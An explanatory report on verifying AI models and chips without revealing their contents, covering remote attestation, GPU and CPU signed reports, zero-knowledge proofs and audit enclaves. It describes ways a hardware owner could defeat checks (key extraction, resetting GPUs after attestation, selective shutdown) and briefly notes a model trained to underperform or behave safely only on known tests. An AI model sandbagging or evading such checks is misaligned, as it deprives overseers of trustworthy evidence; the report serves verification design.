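# Certifying facts about AI chips and workloads without revealing their content

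## What it means to certify a fact without showing the work

Certifying a fact about an AI system means giving an outsider good grounds to believe one specific statement about it, such as its test score or the country where a chip is located, while keeping the rest of the system private. The private part usually includes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which a rival could copy and run. It may also include training data, source code or users' conversations. The methods come from cryptography and computer security, and most are older than the AI systems people now apply them to.

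A regulator may want to know whether a model passed a safety test when the developer will not release the weights. According to Google DeepMind (2026), until recently either the testers had to hand over their prompts, which let the developer see the questions in advance, or the developer had to hand over the weights and risk its intellectual property. In August 2026 the company announced a pilot that avoided both. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an account by the supplier of the software, two outside bodies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body though not a regulator, used its own prompts. The weights and prompts were brought together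 only inside a sealed area of GPUs (the chips that run most large models) in Google's cloud. The testers never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the model's responses. Since Google also ran the machines, the secrecy of the prompts and responses depended on the sealed area keeping Google itself out.

### Who has to convince whom

The prover, here the developer, wants others to believe a claim about its chip, model or workload. The verifier checks the evidence for the claim. The relying party acts on the outcome, for instance by approving a release, and may be the same organisation as the verifier. The terms "verifier" and "relying party" come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Its term for the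 device that generates the evidence is "attester", and the prover is usually whoever owns or rents that device.

Claim, evidence and result are also separate things, as the design in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) illustrates. An auditor and a developer each encrypt what they own and send it into a sealed environment, where the test code runs against the model. The environment outputs a single overall score and a signed report that ties the score to digital fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data. The claim is that the model with this fingerprint got this score on that test. The evidence is the signed report. The result is what a verifier concludes after checking the signature and comparing the fingerprints with the ones it expected.

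A verifier's result can contain much less detail than the evidence behind it. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), a standard format for such reports, allows a verifier to reduce the evidence to pass or fail, or to alter details to protect privacy before passing them on. How much a relying party learns also depends on the route the evidence takes. Birkholz and colleagues compare one arrangement to a passport. The device shows its evidence to a verifier once, receives a result, and then presents only that result to relying parties. In the other arrangement, which they compare to an employer's background check, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. This can expose the evidence to the relying party as well.

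### The tools

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, typically 256 bits, which is the "fingerprint" above. Changing one weight in a model changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. When a device records the hash of its code, firmware or data for later comparison, engineers call that hash a measurement. A match shows that the software is the expected software, but somebody still has to read or test it to establish whether it is any good.

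A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer holds a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that only the holder of the secret key could have signed. For reports about hardware, the secret key belongs to a particular device and is called an attestation key. An unfamiliar public key proves little on its own, so the manufacturer vouches for it by signing a certificate, often through one or two intermediate certificates. The verifier follows this certificate chain up to a root key it already trusts. As Gloria Z (2026) puts it in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a verifier without the chain knows only that some key signed the hash.

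A report that was true when signed can still be out of date. To rule out the replay of an old report, the verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random value, which the device must include in what it signs. Lundblade and colleagues' simplest example contains a 12-byte nonce, a device identifier, a manufacturer number, and the name and version of the software.

A commitment fixes hidden data so that nobody can change it later without being noticed. A common method is to hash the data *m* together with a random string *r* and publish *c* = H(*r*, *m*). The random string stops outsiders from checking guesses about the data by hashing them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask for the value of a function of their choice,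 computed over the committed material.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Confidential computing means running workloads inside TEEs so that data stays protected while in use. However, Gloria Z notes that memory encryption leaves the pattern of memory accesses visible, even though it hides the data.

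Remote attestation combines most of these pieces. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. The verifier sends a nonce. The device measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement and the nonce with a key derived from a secret in the hardware. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of acceptable values. Some AI chips can now sign such reports about themselves.

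A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. It has three properties: an honest prover can always prove a true statement, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of proving a false one, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for language models, the public part consists of the model's declared architecture, its training objective, the test sequences, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score. The weights and the intermediate steps of the calculation stay with the prover. The proof convinces an auditor that the committed weights give the claimed score, without the auditor having to repeat the calculation. The scheme hides the model from the auditor, but because the test sequences are public, it does not hide the test from the developer, which the Google pilot did. Proofs also make running a model slower, by several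 orders of magnitude according to Gloria Z.

### Four kinds of fact

The most basic fact to certify is which hardware and software ran. Remote attestation certifies this, but the verifier has to trust a manufacturer to have built the isolation correctly and guarded its signing keys. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a verifier can narrow this trust by accepting only the keys of specific devices, such as those on its own premises, because someone who physically holds a device can attack it in ways a remote user cannot.

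Property attestation extends the signed report to facts about what a model computes, such as its score on a test. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for large language models in which the verifier has to trust both Intel's processor and NVIDIA's GPU. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust the manufacturers, but does have to believe that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve and that the programmers implemented the proof system correctly. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware and letting each party choose which report to believe, so that they depend less on any one company. They concede that one broken TEE would be enough to leak the weights and the test.

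A verifier can rely on a re-run to confirm how a developer trained a model. The developer keeps records and intermediate copies of the model, and someone repeats selected stretches of the training to check whether they get the same numbers. That person needs the data and weights for each stretch, so the re-run must happen somewhere both sides accept. The original training must also be repeatable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out more than 20 mechanisms for checking rules on models, data and code, and devotes an appendix to replicability.

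A verifier can limit where a chip could be by timing its replies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how landmark servers at known locations send the chip a short message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply after time *t* puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds, for example, puts it within about 1,500 kilometres. Slow or indirect connections make this distance larger than necessary, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains, but they can't make it too small. A cheat could delay the reply, but that would also only increase the distance. Timing doesn't identify which chip replied, so the verifier also needs the chip's signing key, and must therefore rely on the manufacturer again.

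### Why narrow claims attract interest

Much AI regulation depends on figures that companies report about themselves. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to check such numbers. Governments have begun to want a way to check. California's frontier AI law relies on companies to disclose evidence about risks and empowers public bodies to verify what they say, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). In December 2026, US AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

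A government can also demand direct access to a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission require access to a general-purpose model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and have the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Any outside experts must promise confidentiality. This approach suits a regulator with legal power over a company and allows a far wider investigation than certifying a single fact, but two rival states seem unlikely to grant each other such access.

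Earlier disputes over encryption give another reason for caution about broad access. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a built-in government master key, and more generally key escrow, in which a trusted third party keeps copies of decryption keys and hands them over under a lawful order. Many of the computer scientists who criticised those plans in 1997 objected again in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), after officials renewed calls for "exceptional access" to encrypted data. They argued that such access would undo good practice, such as deleting keys after use, and add complexity that can hide security flaws. It would also create "concentrated targets that could attract bad actors", because anyone who stole the keys could read everything they unlocked. They cited a case in which Chinese agents broke into Google's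 database of surveillance targets. A narrow claim is attractive because in principle nobody outside needs access to the content, although how far attestation escapes the objection depends on what a verifier can infer from the answers.

Gloria Z suggests that verification and privacy may not conflict. The hardware that hides a user's conversation from a cloud operator can also attest that every request went through the required safety filters, without anyone reading the conversation.

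### Three questions for every method

A signed report can be trusted only if the assumptions behind it hold. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but they assume that the chips work as described. They leave aside physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping a GPU, and treat side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) as a separate problem. However, a prover that owns the data centre has the access needed for these physical attacks.

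A certified claim can be true but about the wrong thing. Schnabl and colleagues had to test a compressed copy of the language model Llama 3.1, because their enclave lacked the memory for the original. The copy answered 51.4% of a general-knowledge test correctly, against 58.9% for a higher-precision version on a GPU. Their protocol can certify that the copy derives from the full model, but the certified score applies only to the copy. They also add a step that lets users confirm that a reply comes from the model the auditor tested, since a developer could otherwise pass the audit with one model and deploy another. Keeping the test secret also matters, because a developer who knows the questions could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025).

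A certificate can disclose more than the fact it certifies. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that evidence may contain personal or system-identifying information. The device identifier in Lundblade and colleagues' small example is in effect a serial number, so anyone who receives two such reports can tell whether they came from the same machine. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) raises the same worry that checking the outputs of AI systems may itself expose sensitive data. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof discloses the statement it proves, so a developer that answers many narrow questions about a model discloses many facts about it.

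## How a chip signs a report about what it is running

Certifying an AI workload usually requires signed reports from both the CPU, which runs the operating system and the program that loads the model, and the GPU, which does most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's GPUs have been able to sign reports about themselves since the Hopper generation, such as the H100, and newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, can too. Intel (2026), which runs a service for checking such reports, explains that the GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer that runs entirely inside a TEE on the CPU. The virtual machine controls what goes to the GPU, so securing the GPU would protect very little if the virtual machine were not also secured.

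The vendors designed this for cloud customers. Suppose a developer rents a server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU and sends it encrypted model weights. The developer wants to hand over the decryption key only if both chips are genuine and run the expected software. The developer is the verifier, and it distrusts the cloud operator.

### From the factory to the release of a key

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable secret key into fuses on each GPU and issues a certificate for the matching public key. NVIDIA publishes little about what happens next. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed it on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by intercepting the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents. It is still unclear which processor inside the GPU produces the report, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's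 patents name different ones. The researchers think this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the protected part of the chip. On the CPU side, a sealed program from Intel derives a certification key from secrets in the processor, and Intel issues a certificate for it, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues explain in *Proof of Cloud* (2025).

When the GPU starts, its internal processors start in a fixed order, and the firmware for each needs a valid NVIDIA signature before it can run. The GPU then derives its attestation key from its fused secret *s* and H(*f*), a hash of the firmware *f*, so different firmware produces a different key. The GPU signs a certificate for the attestation key with its permanent key, and the verifier later checks that the firmware identifier in this certificate matches the report.

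The CPU, meanwhile, records what the virtual machine loads. It hashes the virtual machine's initial firmware at launch and adds later components to a set of registers. To add a component with hash *m* to a register *R*, it computes

*R*(new) = H(*R*(old), *m*).

Nobody can write a value into the register directly, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. One register covers firmware settings, another covers the operating system's kernel and start-up parameters, and another covers the applications.

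Once the virtual machine is running, the verifier sends a nonce. Software inside the virtual machine creates a fresh key pair and keeps the private key in encrypted memory. Intel's report format has a 64-byte field that this software can fill with any data, such as a hash of the nonce and the new public key together. A sealed Intel program then produces a quote, which is a signed document containing the measurements, the patch level of the CPU's security components and the 64-byte field.

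To verify the GPU, software in the virtual machine next collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the NVIDIA driver, the program the operating system uses to control the GPU. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver, and checks with NVIDIA's servers whether the company has revoked any of the others. It then requests the GPU's report, which must include the nonce. According to Gu and colleagues, the report contains a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions, and 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration.

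To check a list of hashes, a verifier needs the expected values. For the GPU, NVIDIA publishes signed files of reference values for each version of its driver and firmware, and the verifier compares the records one by one. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. For the virtual machine, the relying party has to supply the expected values itself, because neither chipmaker knows what the customer meant to run. This can be difficult because some cloud providers add a layer of their own software beneath the customer's operating system. Rezabek and colleagues point out that outsiders can work out the correct hash of that layer only if its source code is open, and that Microsoft's code for Azure was once closed.

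The developer can now release its secret, the key that decrypts the weights. Intel's *infrastructure setup* guide lists checks a verifier might make on a quote, including whether the free field contains a particular public key. If it does, the developer encrypts the secret with that public key. Only the virtual machine that passed the checks has the matching private key, so only it can decrypt the weights and pass them to the GPU.

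### Tying the two reports together

Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU don't show that the two chips are working together. An operator could try to pair a CPU quote from one machine with a GPU report from another. Intel's checking service accepts evidence from a GPU on a remote server.

The main link between the GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine is an encrypted session. When the driver first contacts the GPU, the two establish a shared master secret through a handshake. On an H100, they derive 44 separate keys from it for commands, data in each direction, wiping memory and other purposes. Because the wires between the CPU and GPU can be tapped, the sender encrypts or signs the contents of each transfer before placing them in a shared buffer, and the receiver decrypts or verifies them.

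The session is only as trustworthy as the driver that opened it. The driver runs inside the virtual machine, so the CPU quote can cover it, provided that the measured software includes the driver. The quote then shows that trusted software is running, and that software has checked the GPU at the other end of the session. If a verifier accepted any virtual machine with a valid Intel signature, without comparing its measurements, a doctored driver could pass on a report from some other genuine GPU.

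Intel's service can check both chips together. It verifies the CPU quote itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, and returns both results in a single signed token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Customers can run NVIDIA's verifier locally instead, but it still has to fetch reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so NVIDIA always sees some trace of the check.

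### What the GPU report contains

NVIDIA's service turns the raw hashes into a list of claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists them all, and the table shows the most important ones, with values from a sample token in Intel's documentation.

| Claim | Value in Intel's sample |
|---|---|
| Hardware model | GB100 (a Blackwell chip) |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 |
| Firmware version | 97.00.D9.00.35 |
| Secure boot on | true |
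| Debugging facilities | disabled |
| Measurements match the reference values | success |
| Nonce matches | true |
| Certificate status | valid |
| Device identifier | a 48-digit number |

Secure boot means that the GPU ran only firmware with a valid signature. The debug claim matters because debugging facilities let engineers look inside a running chip, which the sealed area should prevent.

The claims on the list don't identify which model the GPU ran, on which data or for what purpose. A GPU that answers customer queries and a GPU that trains a dangerous model could return the same claims. The report doesn't count arithmetic operations either, so a European regulator cannot use it to check whether a training run passed the 10²⁵ threshold. Evidence about the workload has to come through the CPU quote, which contains it only if somebody has arranged for the measured software to hash the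 weights or the data.

The report also describes a single moment. Gu and colleagues note that the setting for confidential mode takes effect at the GPU's next reset. An owner could therefore pass the check, reset the GPU into ordinary mode and run something else, and the earlier report would still be true. To monitor the GPU over time, a verifier would have to request reports repeatedly and treat a missing one as suspicious.

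The relying party also has to judge whether the claims a token does include are good enough. In Intel's sample token for a CPU and GPU together, every GPU check passes, but the CPU's patch status is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed. In another sample, two GPUs both have secure boot on and debugging off, but the second fails the comparison with the reference values, which makes the overall result false. A relying party could take the second GPU out of service and keep using the first. NVIDIA's list is also slightly out of date. It defines the architecture check as passing for Ampere or Hopper chips, the two generations before Blackwell, but the Blackwell chips in Intel's samples pass it too.

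The claims depend on a good deal that outsiders cannot inspect. In confidential mode the GPU is supposed to hide its control registers, the settings the host machine normally uses to manage it. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole address range, about 4.2 million positions. They found that 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do. The registers may well be harmless, but a verifier has to take NVIDIA's word for that, as it does for most of the firmware.

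### Speed, and servers with several GPUs

Encryption takes time, which matters to a developer that has to run everything in confidential mode. The most detailed figures on this delay for current hardware come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and then off.

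| Workload | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | 2.8–3.6% |
| The same, with only 256 tokens out | 8 | 14.4% |
| Serving Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | under 1% |
| Training a model of about 43 billion parameters (mixture of experts) | 8 | 11% |
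| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

The slowdown is lost throughput for serving and extra time per step for training. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

The GPU does arithmetic almost as fast in confidential mode, but each instruction the CPU sends it takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which should add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that had taken 4.5. Bundling the instructions avoids nearly all of this delay. The 34–39% loss has a related cause. Standard software normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait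 for the copy. Asad and Grunseid removed that wait with a modification that the main serving programs did not yet include.

The other source of overhead is encrypting traffic between GPUs, which reduced the bandwidth of the links by 10% to 18%, depending on the type of transfer. This affects training more than serving because training involves constant exchanges between GPUs. Better software can't remove this overhead.

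The two authors work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in low numbers. Their main figure of 1–3% applies only to serving on well-configured software. But the comparison itself looks sound, because they changed only the confidential mode and its virtual machine between paired runs, and they report the bad cases next to the good ones. They did not measure how long attestation takes. A developer would also lose some engineering tools, since confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling because that might reveal protected data.

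Confidential computing can now work across several GPUs, although older accounts sometimes state that it can't. Intel's documentation of June 2026 lists attestation of several GPUs for both the H100 and the B200, with up to eight in one request, an overall result and separate claims for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200s with the links between them encrypted. Gu and colleagues had tested only one H100 because their eight-GPU server did not support using several in this mode at the time.

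Work that spans several servers is still harder. Large clusters normally let a network card read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this. Data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU, through the slow encrypted channel at both ends. A new standard for admitting devices such as network cards into the protected area should eventually remove this detour, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it, and they did not measure how much the detour slows the work. The detour matters for governance because the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs across many servers. The published slowdowns of 11–24% come from one server, so they do not include its effect.

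### When the owner is the party under scrutiny

The cloud customer in the example only partly distrusts the operator, because a cloud company would gain little from opening its own servers to steal one customer's model and could lose a great deal if anyone found out. A regulator checking a developer, or a government checking a rival state, may face a prover that owns the building, employs the technicians and has years to work on the hardware. The prover may also have a strong reason to cheat, since passing the check could be worth as much as the model.

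The vendors are fairly open about which attacks they defend against. NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers an attacker who controls all the software on the host machine, taps the connection between CPU and GPU, reloads the GPU's firmware or pulls the GPU out of its slot. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring. Rezabek and colleagues find that Intel and AMD set a similar limit in their security advisories. Their memory encryption protects against someone who passively reads the memory chips, but they treat active tampering with the hardware as out of scope.

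In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys that let them pass GPU attestation. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) noted that the latest attack defeated the protections of all three chipmakers, and objected that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. The vendors can reply that they never promised this. A cloud customer can tolerate the weakness because the provider's guards and locked doors keep attackers away from the servers. Those measures don't help when the suspect is the owner, because the guards work for the owner.

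An extracted key is worse than an ordinary security flaw because the verifier can't detect it. A report forged with the key has a valid signature and an unbroken certificate chain. Trust in the GPU depends on trust in the CPU, so a verifier who can't rely on the CPU quote can't rely on the accompanying GPU report either.

The threat models also leave out availability. Whoever controls the machine can always switch it off. A cloud customer would see this as an outage and complain. Under an inspection regime, an owner could switch the machine off to avoid a question it doesn't want to answer and blame a fault, so the rules would need to set a limit on how many missing reports a verifier will tolerate.

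### Known buildings, sealed cases and revoked keys

One response is to prove where the machine is, as Rezabek and colleagues do with a design they call Proof of Cloud. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that keeps its own record of what the machine loaded and can sign it. The cloud provider issues the certificate for the TPM's key, vouching that the machine is in its data centre. The verifier requests a CPU quote and a TPM report together and checks that their records match. For instance, both should contain the same hash of the virtual machine's firmware and the same values for the operating system's kernel. If somebody pairs a quote from a machine in a basement with a TPM report from a real data centre, the records should not match. The researchers built a prototype on Intel servers in Google's cloud and proved in a formal model that the link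 between the quote and the TPM report holds even if the host's software is malicious. The design does not yet work with AMD's equivalent technology, which records the state of the virtual machine at launch but not what it loads later.

The design treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, on the argument that the provider would lose more in reputation and business by tampering than it could gain. That seems reasonable when a small developer rents machines, but it does not hold when a developer owns the data centres. When outside bodies tested Google's Gemini model inside Google's cloud, a proof that the machines were in a Google data centre would have shown only that Google had physical access to them.

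A simpler variant uses the processor's identity. Each Intel CPU has a unique identifier that quotes can carry. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that cloud providers publish lists of their machines' identifiers. They add that a zero-knowledge proof could show that a machine belongs to one of the listed clouds without revealing which. A regulator could also compile its own list during site inspections, but this would establish only that each machine was intact on the day of the inspection.

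The same paper mentions another approach, in which an outside body certifies the site and the hardware, and sensors detect anyone who opens a machine. It gives Apple's servers for private AI processing as an example. For governance, a tamper-evident enclosure would serve the same purpose. An inspector must be able to tell from a broken seal or an alarm record that somebody got in, but the enclosure doesn't have to keep the owner out. This works better than Proof of Cloud when the owner is the suspect, because it relies on the inspector rather than the owner's reputation. But it brings back the site visits that remote attestation was meant to replace, and the verifier has to believe that a well-funded owner can't open and reseal a case unnoticed.

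Because each device has its own key, NVIDIA can revoke a stolen key without disabling other GPUs. Every time the verifier checks a GPU, it looks up the status of each certificate with NVIDIA and can learn that one has been revoked. A certificate that NVIDIA has put on hold produces a warning. The sample certificates in Intel's documentation run until the year 9999, so only revocation would invalidate the certificate of a GPU that had one like these. But somebody has to discover the theft first, and an owner who extracts a key to deceive a regulator has a strong reason to hide it, unlike researchers, who publish their extractions.

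### What the signatures depend on

Signed reports also rely on the assumption that nobody can calculate a secret key from the public one. Intel's specification for CPU quotes lists ECDSA P-256 signatures. ECDSA is a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves, and P-256 is a particular curve with 256-bit keys. Intel states elsewhere that all its products with this kind of confidential virtual machine support ECDSA attestation. NVIDIA's documentation for its switch systems, which connect GPUs, lists ECDSA with the larger curve P-384 for several components that sign reports. It gives no scheme for the GPU itself, so assuming P-384 there would be a guess.

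These details became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, in tests of its unreleased models, had discovered flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. According to the statement, the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned.

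The statement names no algorithm, so it does not establish that anyone can forge an Intel quote or an NVIDIA report. Three days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the owners and suppliers of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum schemes faster, and experts have tried to infer from its wording which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. He notes that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and the larger P-521, but accepted P-384 and the older scheme RSA as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so the same list might have appeared without any new attack. This weakens Valsorda's inference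 considerably but doesn't refute it. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed, gave the broader advice to assume that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

If Valsorda is right, Intel's quotes are vulnerable and P-384 signatures are safer for now. Following Prince's advice, a verifier should plan for both to become insecure.

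A practical attack on a signature scheme would let an attacker work out the secret key from the public key in the certificate, without touching a machine. Seals and guards would not help, nor would revoking individual keys, because every key of the same type would be equally weak. Old reports would also lose value as evidence, since anyone could have forged them afterwards, unless the verifier had stored them at the time in a record that nobody could alter. Confidentiality has a similar problem. Hurst points out that someone who records encrypted traffic today keeps a copy even if both ends upgrade next year, and for a developer that traffic could include model weights.

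Some chips can move to a new signing scheme more easily than others. Intel's signing keys come from sealed programs, which Intel may be able to replace with an update. NVIDIA's GPUs start from a key in fuses and from boot code that nobody can change, so a chip already in use can move to another scheme only if its designers allowed for it. Hurst advises buyers of long-lived equipment to ask how they could change the algorithm that a device uses to verify its firmware, and warns that the change may require a new circuit board. The same question applies to the algorithm a chip uses to sign its reports. While old and new chips are both in use, a verifier must either accept the old scheme and risk forgeries under it, or reject it and lose the ability to check the old chips.

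The replacement schemes may themselves need replacing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026, researchers using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system depended on HAWK. A chip that has to sign believable reports for ten years would be safer if its makers could change its signature scheme more than once.

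## From "this program ran" to "this model has this property"

A hardware report about which software ran can also establish a fact about a model if that software computes the fact. Suppose a developer and a regulator agree on a short program that loads a model, asks it a list of questions and calculates the share it answers correctly. Both sides read the program and work out its hash. The developer then runs it inside a TEE and gives it the secret weights. The program hashes the weights and the questions as it loads them, computes the score, and ties the hashes and the score to the free field of the hardware's signed quote. The regulator knows what the signed score means because it has read the program, even though it never sees the weights.

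*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) applies the same pattern to datasets and ordinary software as well as models. The system signs each result with a key that its attestation quote authenticates, so anyone can check the result long after the enclave has shut down. It also records facts that exist only while a computation runs, such as how much energy it uses.

An earlier system worked on CPUs alone. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, used Intel's older enclaves, which protect a single application, to certify facts about small classifiers. The largest had 14.7 million parameters. One enclave certified the make-up of a training set, such as its ratio of women to men. Others certified that a model came from a particular training set, that it reached a certain accuracy, or that it produced a particular output. For accuracy, the signed result contains H(*M*), H(*D*) and *A*, where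 *M* is the model, *D* is a test set of *N* questions with known answers, and

*A* = (number of questions in *D* that *M* answers correctly) / *N*.

Each signed result identifies the model by its hash, so a verifier can combine results about the same model. If one result shows that a model produced a particular output and another shows that model's score on a test, the verifier knows that the output came from a model with that score.

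### Language models and datasets too big for memory

PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues built on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA H100, extends this approach to language models. The training data for these models is often too large for a machine's memory, so training software leaves it on disk and fetches records as needed, usually in random order. The prover controls the disk, so if the program hashed the dataset first and read the records later, the prover could swap some of them in between. Hashing each record as the program reads it prevents this, but an ordinary running hash depends on the order of the records, so two honest runs over the same data would give different values.

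PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which gives the same value in any order. The program turns each record into a large number, multiplies all the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime *q* of 2,048 bits:

MSH = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*.

Each factor depends on the record's position as well as its content. Otherwise, the prover could reorder the records, perhaps to bias the model, without changing the product. If the program requests record 2 and the disk returns record 3, the factor becomes *h*(*d*₃, 2) and the final value no longer matches. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once.

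Publishers usually identify a dataset by an ordinary hash, so PAL\*M can also compute both kinds of hash in one pass and certify that they come from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a large collection of text from books. At that rate the whole collection would take a little over nine hours, but the developer would only have to do this once.

Whenever a GPU does part of the work, PAL\*M adds the GPU's own attestation token to the evidence. A prover that attached an ordinary GPU would have no token, so the verifier would reject the result.

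The table lists the main operations PAL\*M can certify. The last column gives the extra time compared with running the same operation in confidential mode without PAL\*M, calculated from the measured run times. For operations that use a dataset, the figures are for data read from disk.

| Operation | What the signed result ties together | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset statistics | A dataset and, for example, its word frequencies | 74% |
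| Preprocessing | A raw dataset and its cleaned version | 60% |
| Training (GPT-2, 124 million parameters) | Data, settings and the finished model | 6% |
| Fine-tuning (three models, about 4 to 8 billion parameters) | The original model, new data and the new model | 1–2% |
| Quantization (storing weights at lower precision) | The original and compressed models | 5% |
| Evaluation on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | Model, test set and score | 8–13% |
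| Chat session of 50 prompts | Model, conversation and latest reply | 4–13% |
| Single prompt | Model, prompt and reply | 84–198% |

The paper's headline figure is lower, under 11% for common operations, partly because it divides the extra time by the total run time rather than the baseline. Most of the variation comes from steps that take about the same time whatever the operation. Hashing an 8-billion-parameter model and its other inputs takes about 27 seconds, hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, and producing the signed reports takes about a second. These times are short compared with hours of fine-tuning but long compared with answering one question. If the test set fits in memory, the program can hash it all at once, and the extra time for MMLU falls to 1–3%.

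These figures leave out the slowdown from confidential mode itself. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured throughput on a single H100 that was 11.5% to 20.2% lower than in ordinary mode. PAL\*M has been shown only on one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. A regulator could use it to certify tests of a mid-sized model, but not yet the training of a frontier model.

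### Running an audit when neither side trusts the other

The design in *Attestable Audits* also hides the test from the developer. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarisation test, and ToxicChat, a set of real user messages that includes attempts to provoke toxic replies. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 compressed to 4 bits per weight, ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, on CPUs only.

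Compression made the model worse at some tasks. Its summaries scored about 0.47 for similarity to reference summaries, compared with 0.58 for a 16-bit version on a GPU. It gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the ToxicChat prompts, compared with 2.6% for the 16-bit version.

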